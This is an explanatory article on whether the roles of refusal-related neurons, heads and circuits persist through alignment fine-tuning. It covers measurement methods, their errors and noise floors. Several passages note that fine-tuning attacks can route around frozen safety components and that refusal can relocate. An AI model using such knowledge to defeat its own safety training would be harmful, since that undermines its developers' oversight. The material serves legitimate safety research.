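# Do the functional roles of network components stay fixed through alignment fine-tuning?

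## Background: network components, alignment fine-tuning and the premise that roles persist

A large language model is trained in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. In alignment fine-tuning, developers use worked examples, preferences or rewards to train it to behave as they want, such as by following instructions or refusing dangerous requests. In most fine-tuning, the optimiser determines which parts of the network change. In structure-aware alignment, developers first measure which parts are responsible for a behaviour, usually refusal, and then either train only those parts or protect them while training the rest.

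A network component can be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. Its functional role is what it does for a given behaviour, as measured by a particular method. A role map lists components and their roles. Researchers make the map from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the network), and further training then changes the network. Role persistence is the premise that the map stays correct during and after that training.

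### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; Llama-3.1-8B, a model common in this research, has 32. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result, so that what travels up the stack is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

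$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the sum that arrives from below, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the layer's attention block, $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is its feed-forward block, and $h'_\ell$ is the sum once attention has added its part. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Follow it down to the bottom of the stack, and the state at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier blocks wrote.

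Because the blocks' contributions are added together, a researcher can isolate what one block added, or delete it, and see how the network's output changes. Each block also takes as input a sum that includes the output of every earlier block. Training changes weights, the numbers stored inside the blocks, but roles show up in activations, the numbers that a particular input produces. A neuron can therefore act differently after training even if its own weights never changed, because training changed its inputs.

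Attention blocks move information between token positions. Each block has several attention heads working in parallel. At every position, a head computes three short vectors from the running sum: a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at the current position against the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. The head then multiplies this average by another matrix and adds the result to the running sum. In this way, a head can carry the name of a chemical from the middle of a prompt to its end, where the answer begins.

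Feed-forward blocks treat each position separately. In the models that *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) examines, as in most recent ones, the block has the form

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,[\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)]$$

The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each map the vector to a longer one, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the result back to the original length. Each entry of the long intermediate vector is a neuron. An active neuron adds its column of $W_{\text{down}}$, scaled by its activation, to the running sum.

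That is the usual meaning of "neuron", but some papers on safety neurons (neurons that a detection method ranks as important for recognising or refusing harmful requests) use the word differently. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts every row of all three matrices as a neuron. One of the methods tested in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) also counts rows or columns of the attention matrices. The percentages of neurons said to carry refusal therefore can't be compared between these papers without conversion.

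Another drawback of analysing single neurons is that many respond to several concepts that seem unrelated. Researchers therefore also look for directions, which are unit vectors $r$ in activation space. The dot product $r \cdot h$ gives a direction's strength in a state $h$. The best-known example is the refusal direction. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) summarises the original finding that removing this direction from the residual stream prevents refusal of harmful prompts, while adding it triggers refusal of harmless ones. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only way the network represents refusal.

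### How fine-tuning changes the network

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on pairs of prompts and good responses. The loss is the negative log-probability of each next token, as in pretraining, but developers commonly compute it only on the response. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a paper on training a research agent, writes this as $-\sum_t m_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $m_t$ is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for instructions and tool outputs. For safety, developers typically pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers.

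Preference optimisation uses comparisons instead of model answers to copy. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the most common form, each training item holds a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

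Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, $\beta$ sets how sensitive the loss is to departures from that copy, and $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the first step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. The loss then falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, even if both responses become less likely.

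Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a model that can follow questions, collect human preferences to train a reward model, and then optimise the language model against that reward model (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A newer variant replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance against the known solution to a maths problem. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the objective as the expected value of $r(x,y) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the reward minus a penalty for diverging from a reference model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, notes that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own current outputs, whereas DPO trains on a fixed dataset.

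Developers combine these stages in different orders. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open model of that name, describes the common sequence of SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, but one line of Olmo 3 models goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 8B, one of the models that *Represented but misread* (2026) follows checkpoint by checkpoint, went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), teams often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work. A model "before alignment" can therefore have anywhere from one to four rounds of training ahead of it, and a map of component roles made from the pretrained model may have to stay accurate through training on several different losses.

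Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can run any of these stages while training far fewer parameters. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices, $W' = W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold 131,072, or 128 times fewer. LoRA limits how complex the change can be but not where it falls, since $BA$ generally changes every row of $W$. Yu and colleagues confine training to chosen neurons by inserting a diagonal matrix $M$ of zeros and ones, $W' = W + MBA$, so that only the rows of those neurons can change. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) does much the same for models that also take images.

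### The recipe in three steps

Structure-aware methods differ in their details, but they all measure the roles of components, select the components that matter, and then either restrict training to those components or protect them from it. As a small example, suppose a housing company runs an assistant that must never give out a building's door code, and one of the assistant's feed-forward layers has ten neurons.

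1. An engineer feeds in a hundred requests for the code and a hundred ordinary questions, and records the average activation of each neuron on both sets. Neurons 3 and 7 are far more active on the requests for the code.
2. The engineer sets a threshold, and only these two pass it. They are the role map.
3. To strengthen refusal, the engineer trains on examples of refusal and lets only the weights of neurons 3 and 7 change. Or, when the company later wants the assistant to speak French, the engineer freezes neurons 3 and 7 and trains everything else.

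Existing methods differ in which components they train. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains clusters of safety neurons, while *Hierarchical Alignment* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) trains a third of the layers at a time. Confining an update is attractive because it takes less compute and should leave unrelated abilities alone. Protecting a region from updates should keep refusal intact while a customer adapts the model.

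### Four premises behind the recipe

The step from "these neurons carry refusal now" to "train or freeze these neurons" needs more than an accurate measurement. It needs four things to be true:

1. The behaviour is local: a small part of the network carries it.
2. The measurement finds the right components.
3. Those components keep their roles while training runs.
4. No other component takes the behaviour over.

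Any one of these can fail while the other three hold. The French training of the door-code assistant, with neurons 3 and 7 frozen, shows how this can happen.

The first premise is locality, meaning that refusal depends only on the few neurons the engineer freezes. If all ten neurons contribute equally to refusal and neurons 3 and 7 merely have the largest activations, freezing those two protects only a fifth of what produces the refusals, even though both are genuine refusal neurons that keep their roles and are not replaced. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) makes a version of this premise a formal assumption, "Sparse Safety Localization", which says that a sparse subset of feed-forward neurons can effectively influence safety-related behaviour. That is enough for someone who wants to strengthen refusal through those neurons, but protecting refusal by freezing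 them also requires that it cannot be damaged anywhere else. The title of *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* states a contrary conclusion, at least for linear subspaces.

The second premise fails if the engineer's test requests all contained the word "code" and neurons 3 and 7 respond to that word, while neurons 4 and 9 produce refusal. Refusal is still local and every neuron keeps its role, but the engineer has frozen the wrong pair. Li and colleagues looked for this kind of error in already aligned models and in models that they adapted for safety with LoRA. They ran published methods for finding "safety regions" on ten sets of harmful prompts each, and computed what share of the components found in any of the ten regions appeared in all ten. The share was between 0.28 and 0.72 in most settings, but 0.01 for one method on one model. They could not reproduce a fourth method, which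 selects layers. Overlap across ten sets is a strict standard, because each extra set can lower the overlap but never raise it. Still, a region that depends this much on the choice of prompts partly reflects those prompts.

A second problem is that the measurement can correctly locate a computation but be wrong about where to intervene. The evidence comes from editing stored facts, which is a different problem from refusal. Causal tracing locates a fact by corrupting the input, then restoring internal states one at a time to see which bring the answer back. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the layers it identifies with the layers where editing the fact succeeds. The tracing results explained at most 3.2% more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) later tested two models that generate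 text by filling in masked tokens, and found that the match depends on the model. The correlation between tracing and editing across layers was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other.

The third premise is that roles persist. In the example, French training changes the earlier layers that feed neuron 7. Neuron 7's own weights are frozen, but it no longer receives the signal that used to activate it, so neuron 3 alone drives the refusals. The original measurement was correct, and no neuron outside the map has taken on the role, but half the map is now wrong because neuron 7 no longer contributes to refusals.

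There are reasons to expect roles to persist. Fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining, and low-rank updates are simple. *What Broke & Why* describes reinforcement learning as only reshaping attempts that a model already makes, which at least suggests that it uses mechanisms the model already has. But the losses above for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning all score output probabilities, as does the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Two networks that assign the same probabilities get the same score even if their components divide the work differently, so nothing in the objective itself requires a component to keep its role.

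The fourth premise fails when components take on a role they did not have before, which is called recruitment. Suppose neurons 3 and 7 still produce refusals in English exactly as before, but neuron 5 starts to produce refusals in French. Every entry on the map is still true, but the map is now incomplete, and an engineer who relies on it to adjust refusals will miss the French ones. Protection is more vulnerable to recruitment than restriction is, because freezing a few components leaves all the others free to learn.

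Training can recruit neurons into a new role. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to find names of people, places and organisations, then deleted the half of its neurons most strongly tied to place names. The model's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data it had recovered to 0.915, and neurons in earlier layers had picked up the concept. Because this was task fine-tuning after deliberate damage, it shows that other neurons can take over but gives little evidence of how often they do so in an undamaged network. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) and *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) both found that freezing the parts of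 an aligned model identified as safety-critical did not reliably preserve refusal during later fine-tuning.

A failure of the second premise can easily look like a failure of the fourth. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed single attention layers from a language model and saw other layers compensate immediately, without any training. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this apparent repair is a coupling already present in the intact model, where some components oppose others. If so, some components that seem to take over a role during training may have contributed to it all along, and the original map left them out. To tell the two failures apart, researchers need to measure the backup components both before and after training.

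### Three training situations

Much of the disagreement about whether roles persist comes from studying different kinds of training. The most important case for alignment is the first fine-tuning of a base model, which has only been pretrained. Component roles are harder to map in a base model because the behaviour of interest is weak or inconsistent. Yu and colleagues found that base versions of three models refused between 15.6% and 48% of a set of harmful queries, so refusal was measurable, but alignment would have to increase it greatly. For their alignment runs, they replaced one of the three, Mistral-7B, with its instruction-tuned version because the base model did not follow the instruction format reliably.

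Task fine-tuning has been studied the longest. It trains a pretrained network on a task such as entity recognition or sentiment classification, with no refusal or preference involved. The place-name experiment is an example. Such studies can track a component's role closely because the task is simple and the models are small, but they are relevant to alignment only to the extent that the two kinds of training change a network in similar ways. A narrow task with one right answer per input may well require less reorganisation than a change in how a model responds to every kind of request. It may also allow more, because the network doesn't need to preserve its other abilities.

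Later fine-tuning of an aligned model can be further safety training, harmless adaptation by a customer, or a deliberate attack. In all three cases the aligned behaviour is fully present at the start, which makes it easier to identify the components responsible for it. But an attacker trains the network to get round its refusals, which favours changes that bypass any frozen components, while further safety training pushes the other way. If freezing components fails to preserve refusals under attack, that is therefore poor evidence that roles shift during ordinary alignment.

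Many papers use "base" to mean only the model from which an experiment starts, so a "base model" may already have gone through alignment training. Zhang and Dong's "base models", for example, are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, both of which were aligned before the experiment began.

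## What a functional role is, and what counts as drift

Whether neuron 7 of the door-code assistant keeps its role during French training depends on what the engineer measures. Researchers use the word "role" in at least five senses, and each has its own test.

| Sense of "role" | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| What the component responds to | Record its activation on contrasting inputs, such as harmful and harmless requests |
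| What a probe can read from it | Train a small classifier to predict a property of the input from its activation |
| What breaks without it | Delete or replace its activation and measure the change in behaviour |
| What it connects to | Delete or replace only the signal it sends to one other component |
| Whether its weights change | Subtract its weights at one checkpoint from its weights at another |

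A method can detect a component's role in one sense but rely on its role in another. Behrouzi and colleagues, for instance, train a linear probe in each layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and keep the neurons whose probe weights are positive and far above the layer's average. These neurons carry readable information about harmfulness, but training them to strengthen refusal assumes that they also affect whether the model refuses.

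A component's role can change in some of the five senses while staying fixed in others. Suppose neuron 3 is active only on requests for the door code, and its output pushes the assistant towards refusal. The table lists five things that training could do and which facts about neuron 3 each would change.

| What training does | Responds to | Probe can read | Breaks without it | Connects to | Own weights |
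|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles neuron 3's row of $W_{\text{up}}$ and halves its column of $W_{\text{down}}$ | same | same | same | same | **changed** |
| Sets its column of $W_{\text{down}}$ to zero | same | same | **changed** | **changed** | **changed** |
| Alters earlier layers so that their signal no longer reaches it | **changed** | **changed** | **changed** | **changed** | same |
| Teaches neuron 5 to trigger refusal by itself | same | same | **changed** | same | same |
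| Reroutes its effect through a later attention head, at equal strength | same | same | same | **changed** | same |

Doubling the row and halving the column doesn't change the neuron's contribution, but a comparison of weights would show a large change. Conversely, if neuron 5 learns to trigger refusal by itself, neuron 3 itself is unchanged, but deleting it no longer stops refusals, because a neuron's causal importance depends on the rest of the network. What a neuron responds to can also change without affecting what a probe can read from it. If neuron 3 flipped, becoming inactive on code requests and active on everything else, a newly trained probe could still tell the two kinds of request apart just as well.

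Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found such a gap in ordinary task fine-tuning. They trained every parameter of four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For each layer, they compared how much its attention patterns had changed with its causal importance after fine-tuning. The layers that changed most were often not the important ones, so the size of a change is a poor substitute for a test of importance. Because they measured importance in the fine-tuned models, the result doesn't show whether fine-tuning changed the layers' importance.

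### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation overwrites a component's activation with a constant. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the component's average over a dataset. Suppose a neuron sits at 5 on ordinary questions and rises to 6 on code requests. Zeroing it removes both the extra 1 that signals a code request and the baseline of 5 that later layers were trained with, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to code requests. Mean ablation keeps the neuron near its usual value and removes only the variation.

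Activation patching is more selective. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect, a "clean" prompt that produces the behaviour and a "corrupted" one that does not. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the clean prompt while replacing one component's activation with its saved value. The change in output is the component's effect. The choice of prompts determines what the test can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which swapping activations between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while swapping between English and Italian versions of the first prompt locates the parts that handle language.

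The direction of the swap also matters. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") tests whether a component is necessary, while copying clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient. If refusal needs neurons 3 and 7 together, noising either one breaks it, but denoising either one alone restores nothing. If either one is enough, noising one alone changes nothing, but denoising one alone restores refusal. So if training changed refusal from needing both neurons to needing only one of them, a noising test would find both necessary before training and neither necessary after, although both still contribute.

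The backup components that McGrath and colleagues observed cause a milder form of the same problem. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that backups compensate for about 70% of a removed component's contribution. Removing a component that normally adds 10 units would then make it seem to add only 3. If fine-tuning strengthens the backups, the component's measured importance falls further even though it still adds 10.

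Researchers test a connection with path patching, which lets the replaced activation reach only one later component. In the table above, path patching would detect the rerouting of neuron 3 through a later head. Ordinary patching would miss it because the result would be the same before and after.

### Edge attribution patching and its errors

Patching every connection separately is slow. GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 connections (edges) between its attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and each needs its own run of the model for every pair of prompts. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score all the edges with two forward passes and one backward pass. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effect of corrupting the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

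$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s)$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean prompt $s$, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. The score multiplies the change in the signal by the loss's sensitivity to that signal. Researchers keep the edges with the largest absolute scores as the circuit. To score a whole component, *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes adding up the absolute scores of all its edges. A component whose edges push in opposite directions can therefore rank high even if its total effect is close to zero.

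EAP is a first-order approximation, so it treats the loss as a straight line. Suppose the probability of refusal is $\sigma(a)$, the logistic function of one activation $a$, which is 6 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.5, a fall of 0.498. But the curve is almost flat at 6, where its slope is 0.0025, so the first-order estimate is a fall of only 0.015, more than 30 times too small. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduces EAP-IG, a variant that reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Averaging over five evenly spaced points on this curve gives an estimated fall of 0.35, much closer to 0.498.

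A second error arises when a component's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises refusal by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the head falls in the ranking. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify both cancellation and flat curves as causes of missed components. They counter cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute estimates.

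These errors are large in practice. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the approximate scores explained only 27% of the variance in true patching effects, though the method still recovered known circuits well, which requires less precision. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested the version that scores components instead of edges. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most important components ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true patching but 27th by the approximation.

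Zhang and Wang also traced the source of the error. If patching changes an activation by $\delta$, the leading term that the approximation omits is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. This term depends mainly on how the later layers respond, and hardly at all on the component's own curvature. This is a problem for measuring drift because fine-tuning alters the later layers, so a head's approximate score can change between two checkpoints while its true effect stays the same.

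Patching the highest-ranked candidates at both checkpoints rules out components that the approximation overrated, but it doesn't find those the approximation missed. Li, Sen and colleagues checked their EAP results this way. Corrupting the top 400 edges cut task performance by 79% to 86%, but corrupting 400 random edges also cut it by 44% to 67%. A large drop therefore means little unless it is compared with the drop from a random set of the same size.

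### Four changes that go by the name of drift

Suppose that before training, deleting neuron 3 lowers the refusal rate by 40 percentage points and deleting neuron 5 has no effect. Four different things can then happen:

- **The role weakens.** Deleting neuron 3 now costs only 15 points, and no other neuron has taken over the rest.
- **The role moves.** Deleting neuron 3 costs nothing, and deleting neuron 5 costs 40 points.
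- **The role spreads by recruitment.** Deleting neuron 3 still costs 40 points, but deleting neuron 5 now costs 20.
- **The role changes in kind.** Deleting neuron 3 still costs 40 points, but it now responds to an insistent tone instead of to a mention of the door code.

Comparing two role maps detects some of these changes better than others. It misses a weakening until the neuron falls below the threshold for inclusion, and it never detects a change in kind, because neuron 3 is in both maps. If the map always holds the same number of neurons, recruitment looks like replacement, because neuron 5 displaces the lowest-ranked neuron, whose role may not have weakened. If the map instead includes every neuron above a fixed score, it grows.

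An engineer who misses the change in kind still has the right neuron but will misjudge which requests it detects.

### Same location, same effect, same function

Finding the same heads or neurons on two maps shows only that their location is the same, which can be weak evidence that their role is the same. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models without any further training. The EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap (the number of shared items divided by the number in either set) of 0.56 when the units were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Many of the shared components were general-purpose, so they would appear on almost any map, before or after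 training.

For single neurons, the pattern reversed. Removing a task's own neurons did much more damage than removing another task's, but the neurons in the circuit varied from example to example. Neurons found in the circuits of at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 3.9% of each example's circuit, compared with 88.6% for the larger components. Heads and blocks may therefore seem to keep their roles partly because every task uses them. Neurons may seem to lose theirs partly because a task uses different neurons for different prompts, even when the model hasn't changed.

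Removing components at both checkpoints can show that their effect is the same, if the researcher also removes an equal number of random components of the same type for comparison. But two components can have the same effect for different reasons. For example, deleting either the neuron that recognises a door-code request or the one that starts the words "I can't" would stop the refusal.

Evidence that a component has the same function in two models requires a closer test, such as moving its activation from one model into the other and checking whether it plays the same role there. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ran tests of location, effect and function on three models they had fine-tuned on harmful advice. They found shared heads whose outputs were partly interchangeable, but this does not establish that the heads compute the same thing.

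High overlap can also mislead, because a circuit that keeps 95% of its components after training may have lost the few that the behaviour requires. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG circuits both had high overlap with reference circuits, yet the EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better on many tasks.

### The noise floor

Running circuit detection twice on the same checkpoint rarely gives the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on unchanged models. When they resampled the prompts with replacement, pairs of circuits had a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.561. The mean was 0.790 with new prompts of the same type and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. They tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, well above the 0.561 they measured.

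Some of this disagreement is real variation between inputs. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of an edge varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half its mean. EAP added noise, and the standard deviation of its scores often exceeded the mean. Changing the method adds further disagreement. Li and Subramani applied two attribution methods to the same task and model, and the circuits overlapped by only 0.23 for heads and blocks and 0.16 for neurons. Comparing a "before" map from one method with an "after" map from another would therefore show large drift even if the model had not changed.

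Drift therefore has to mean a change larger than the disagreement between repeated measurements of one checkpoint. That disagreement is the noise floor. If two maps each hold $k$ components and share $s$ of them, their Jaccard overlap is $J = s/(2k - s)$, which rearranges to

$$s = \frac{2kJ}{1 + J}$$

Suppose an engineer's maps each hold 1,000 neurons.

1. Before training, the engineer runs the detection twice and gets an overlap of 0.768, which happens to be the average that Behrouzi and colleagues measured when they repeated their own detection with new random seeds. The formula gives $2 \times 1000 \times 0.768 / 1.768$, or about 869 shared neurons. The other 131 differ although the model is the same.
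2. After training, a new map shares 800 neurons with the first one, an overlap of 0.667. Training seems to have replaced 200 neurons.
3. Noise alone would have replaced about 131, so only about 69 of the 200 exceed the noise.

If the engineer had not repeated the detection, they would have overstated the drift almost threefold. If the noise floor were 0.561, two maps of the same checkpoint would share only about 719 neurons, so an overlap of 800 neurons after training would not be evidence of drift.

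The low end of the scale is the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of 1,000 neurons from a network with 100,000 would share $1000^2/100{,}000 = 10$ on average, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.005. If the sets share 800 neurons, the overlap is far above chance and most of the map has persisted. A paper that reports only above-chance overlap has shown that some of the map persists, but not that training left it intact.

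The figure of 69 is an estimate that assumes noise and training replace different neurons. If they act independently instead, training keeps 800/869 of the neurons that would otherwise have stayed in the first map, which implies that about 79 of its 1,000 neurons drifted. The count also doesn't identify which neurons drifted. To find them, the engineer would need to run detection several times at each checkpoint and look for neurons that appear in nearly every map before training and in almost none afterwards. The repeated detections also have to vary whatever differs between the two measurements. If the engineer writes new test prompts after training, a noise floor measured by varying only random seeds leaves out the variation caused by the prompts.

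### The drift rate

Comparing two checkpoints shows how much a map has changed, but not when. The drift rate is the overlap with the first map plotted against training steps, and the slope of that curve shows how fast the map is drifting at any point. The curve should start at the noise floor, which is 869 shared neurons in the example, rather than at 1,000.

Two training runs could both end with 800 shared neurons after 1,000 steps. In one, the number falls to 805 within the first 100 steps and then barely changes, so the engineer could measure the roles again at step 100 and use the new map for the rest of the run. In the other, the number falls by about 7 every 100 steps, so any map slowly goes out of date. Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one would miss this steady decline, because a loss of 7 neurons is too small to detect against noise of 131.

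Steps are an imperfect unit because a step changes the weights more when the learning rate is high. The noise floor can also shift as the model trains. Li and Subramani studied OLMo-2-1B during pretraining and found that the circuits for a task's examples shared the most components within the first 32 billion tokens, and fewer later. If fine-tuning has a similar effect, a noise floor measured at the first checkpoint would be too strict for later ones, and ordinary noise would be mistaken for drift. The engineer therefore needs to run detection several times at every checkpoint on the curve.

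## Representation similarity: how much each layer changes, and what CKA cannot show

Detecting circuits at every checkpoint is slow and noisy, so many researchers studying fine-tuning compare whole layers instead. They run the same inputs through the model before and after training and summarise how similar a layer's activations are in one number. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the layer still arranges the inputs in the same way. Studies using CKA and similar measures are the main evidence for the common claim that fine-tuning mostly changes the layers nearest the output. If the claim holds for alignment, a map of component roles should stay accurate longer in the lower layers than in the upper ones. But a layer's score reveals very little about its individual neurons.

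### Linear CKA, term by term

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define linear CKA as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

$X$ holds the activations before training, with one row per input and one column per neuron. $Y$ holds the activations after training, on the same inputs. The researcher first centres each column by subtracting its average.

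- $Y^\top X$ is a table that pairs every neuron after training with every neuron before training. An entry is far from zero if the two neurons' activations vary together across the inputs. The numerator squares all the entries and adds them up.
- $\|X^\top X\|_F$ measures how strongly the old neurons vary, alone and together. It is the square root of the sum of squares in the table that pairs the old neurons with each other.
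- $\|Y^\top Y\|_F$ is the same quantity for the new neurons. Dividing by both keeps the score between 0 and 1.

$XX^\top$ holds the similarity between each pair of inputs before training, and $YY^\top$ holds the same similarities after training. Multiplying these matrices entry by entry and summing the products also gives the numerator, so CKA is high when inputs that were alike before training are still alike afterwards.

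The score doesn't depend on overall scale, so doubling every activation leaves it unchanged. Rotating the activation space, which includes any reordering of the neurons, also leaves it unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure unaffected by rotation because they were comparing networks trained from different random starting points, where neuron 3 of one network has no relation to neuron 3 of another. In a test on ten image classifiers of this kind, CKA matched a layer to its counterpart in another network 99.3% of the time, while the best of the other measures did so 45.4% of the time.

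Fine-tuning, however, starts from the model's earlier weights, so each neuron has an obvious counterpart in the original model. CKA discards this correspondence.

### Two neurons that swap roles

Suppose that in the door-code assistant, neuron 3 responds to requests for the code and neuron 5 responds to French. Training then swaps them.

| Input | Neuron 3 before | Neuron 5 before | Neuron 3 after | Neuron 5 after |
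|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code request in English | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Code request in French | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary question in English | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary question in French | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

1. Every column averages 1, so centring turns each 2 into +1 and each 0 into −1.
2. To fill in $Y^\top X$, multiply each new column by each old one and add up. New neuron 3 against old neuron 3 gives −1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. New neuron 3 against old neuron 5 gives 4. New neuron 5 gives 4 against old neuron 3 and 0 against old neuron 5.
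3. The numerator is 0² + 4² + 4² + 0² = 32.
4. $X^\top X$ has 4 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, so its norm is √32. $Y^\top Y$ is identical, and the denominator is √32 × √32 = 32.
5. CKA is 32/32 = 1.

The swap shows up in the diagonal of $Y^\top X$, where both entries are zero because neither neuron's new activations correlate with its old ones. CKA cannot detect the swap because it combines the diagonal and off-diagonal entries into one sum.

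The effect on the assistant depends on the output weights. If the two neurons also swap their columns of $W_{\text{down}}$, the feed-forward block's output stays the same, and so does the assistant's behavior. If they keep their old columns, neuron 3 still pushes towards refusal but now does so for anything in French, so the assistant refuses requests in French and may give the door code to anyone who asks in English. In both cases, CKA on the neurons is 1 and the engineer's map is wrong.

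Most of the studies below measure the residual stream, which gives even less direct evidence about neurons. The harmless version of the swap would leave the residual stream unchanged on every input, so no comparison of residual streams could detect that the neurons had changed places.

### Small but important changes

CKA also gives more weight to directions along which activations vary a lot. Suppose a layer varies along two directions, one with ten times the standard deviation of the other, and training replaces the weaker one with something unrelated to either. The variances are in the ratio 100 to 1, so CKA is 100² / (100² + 1²), or 0.9999. If the weaker direction governed refusal, the layer would still score almost 1 after losing it.

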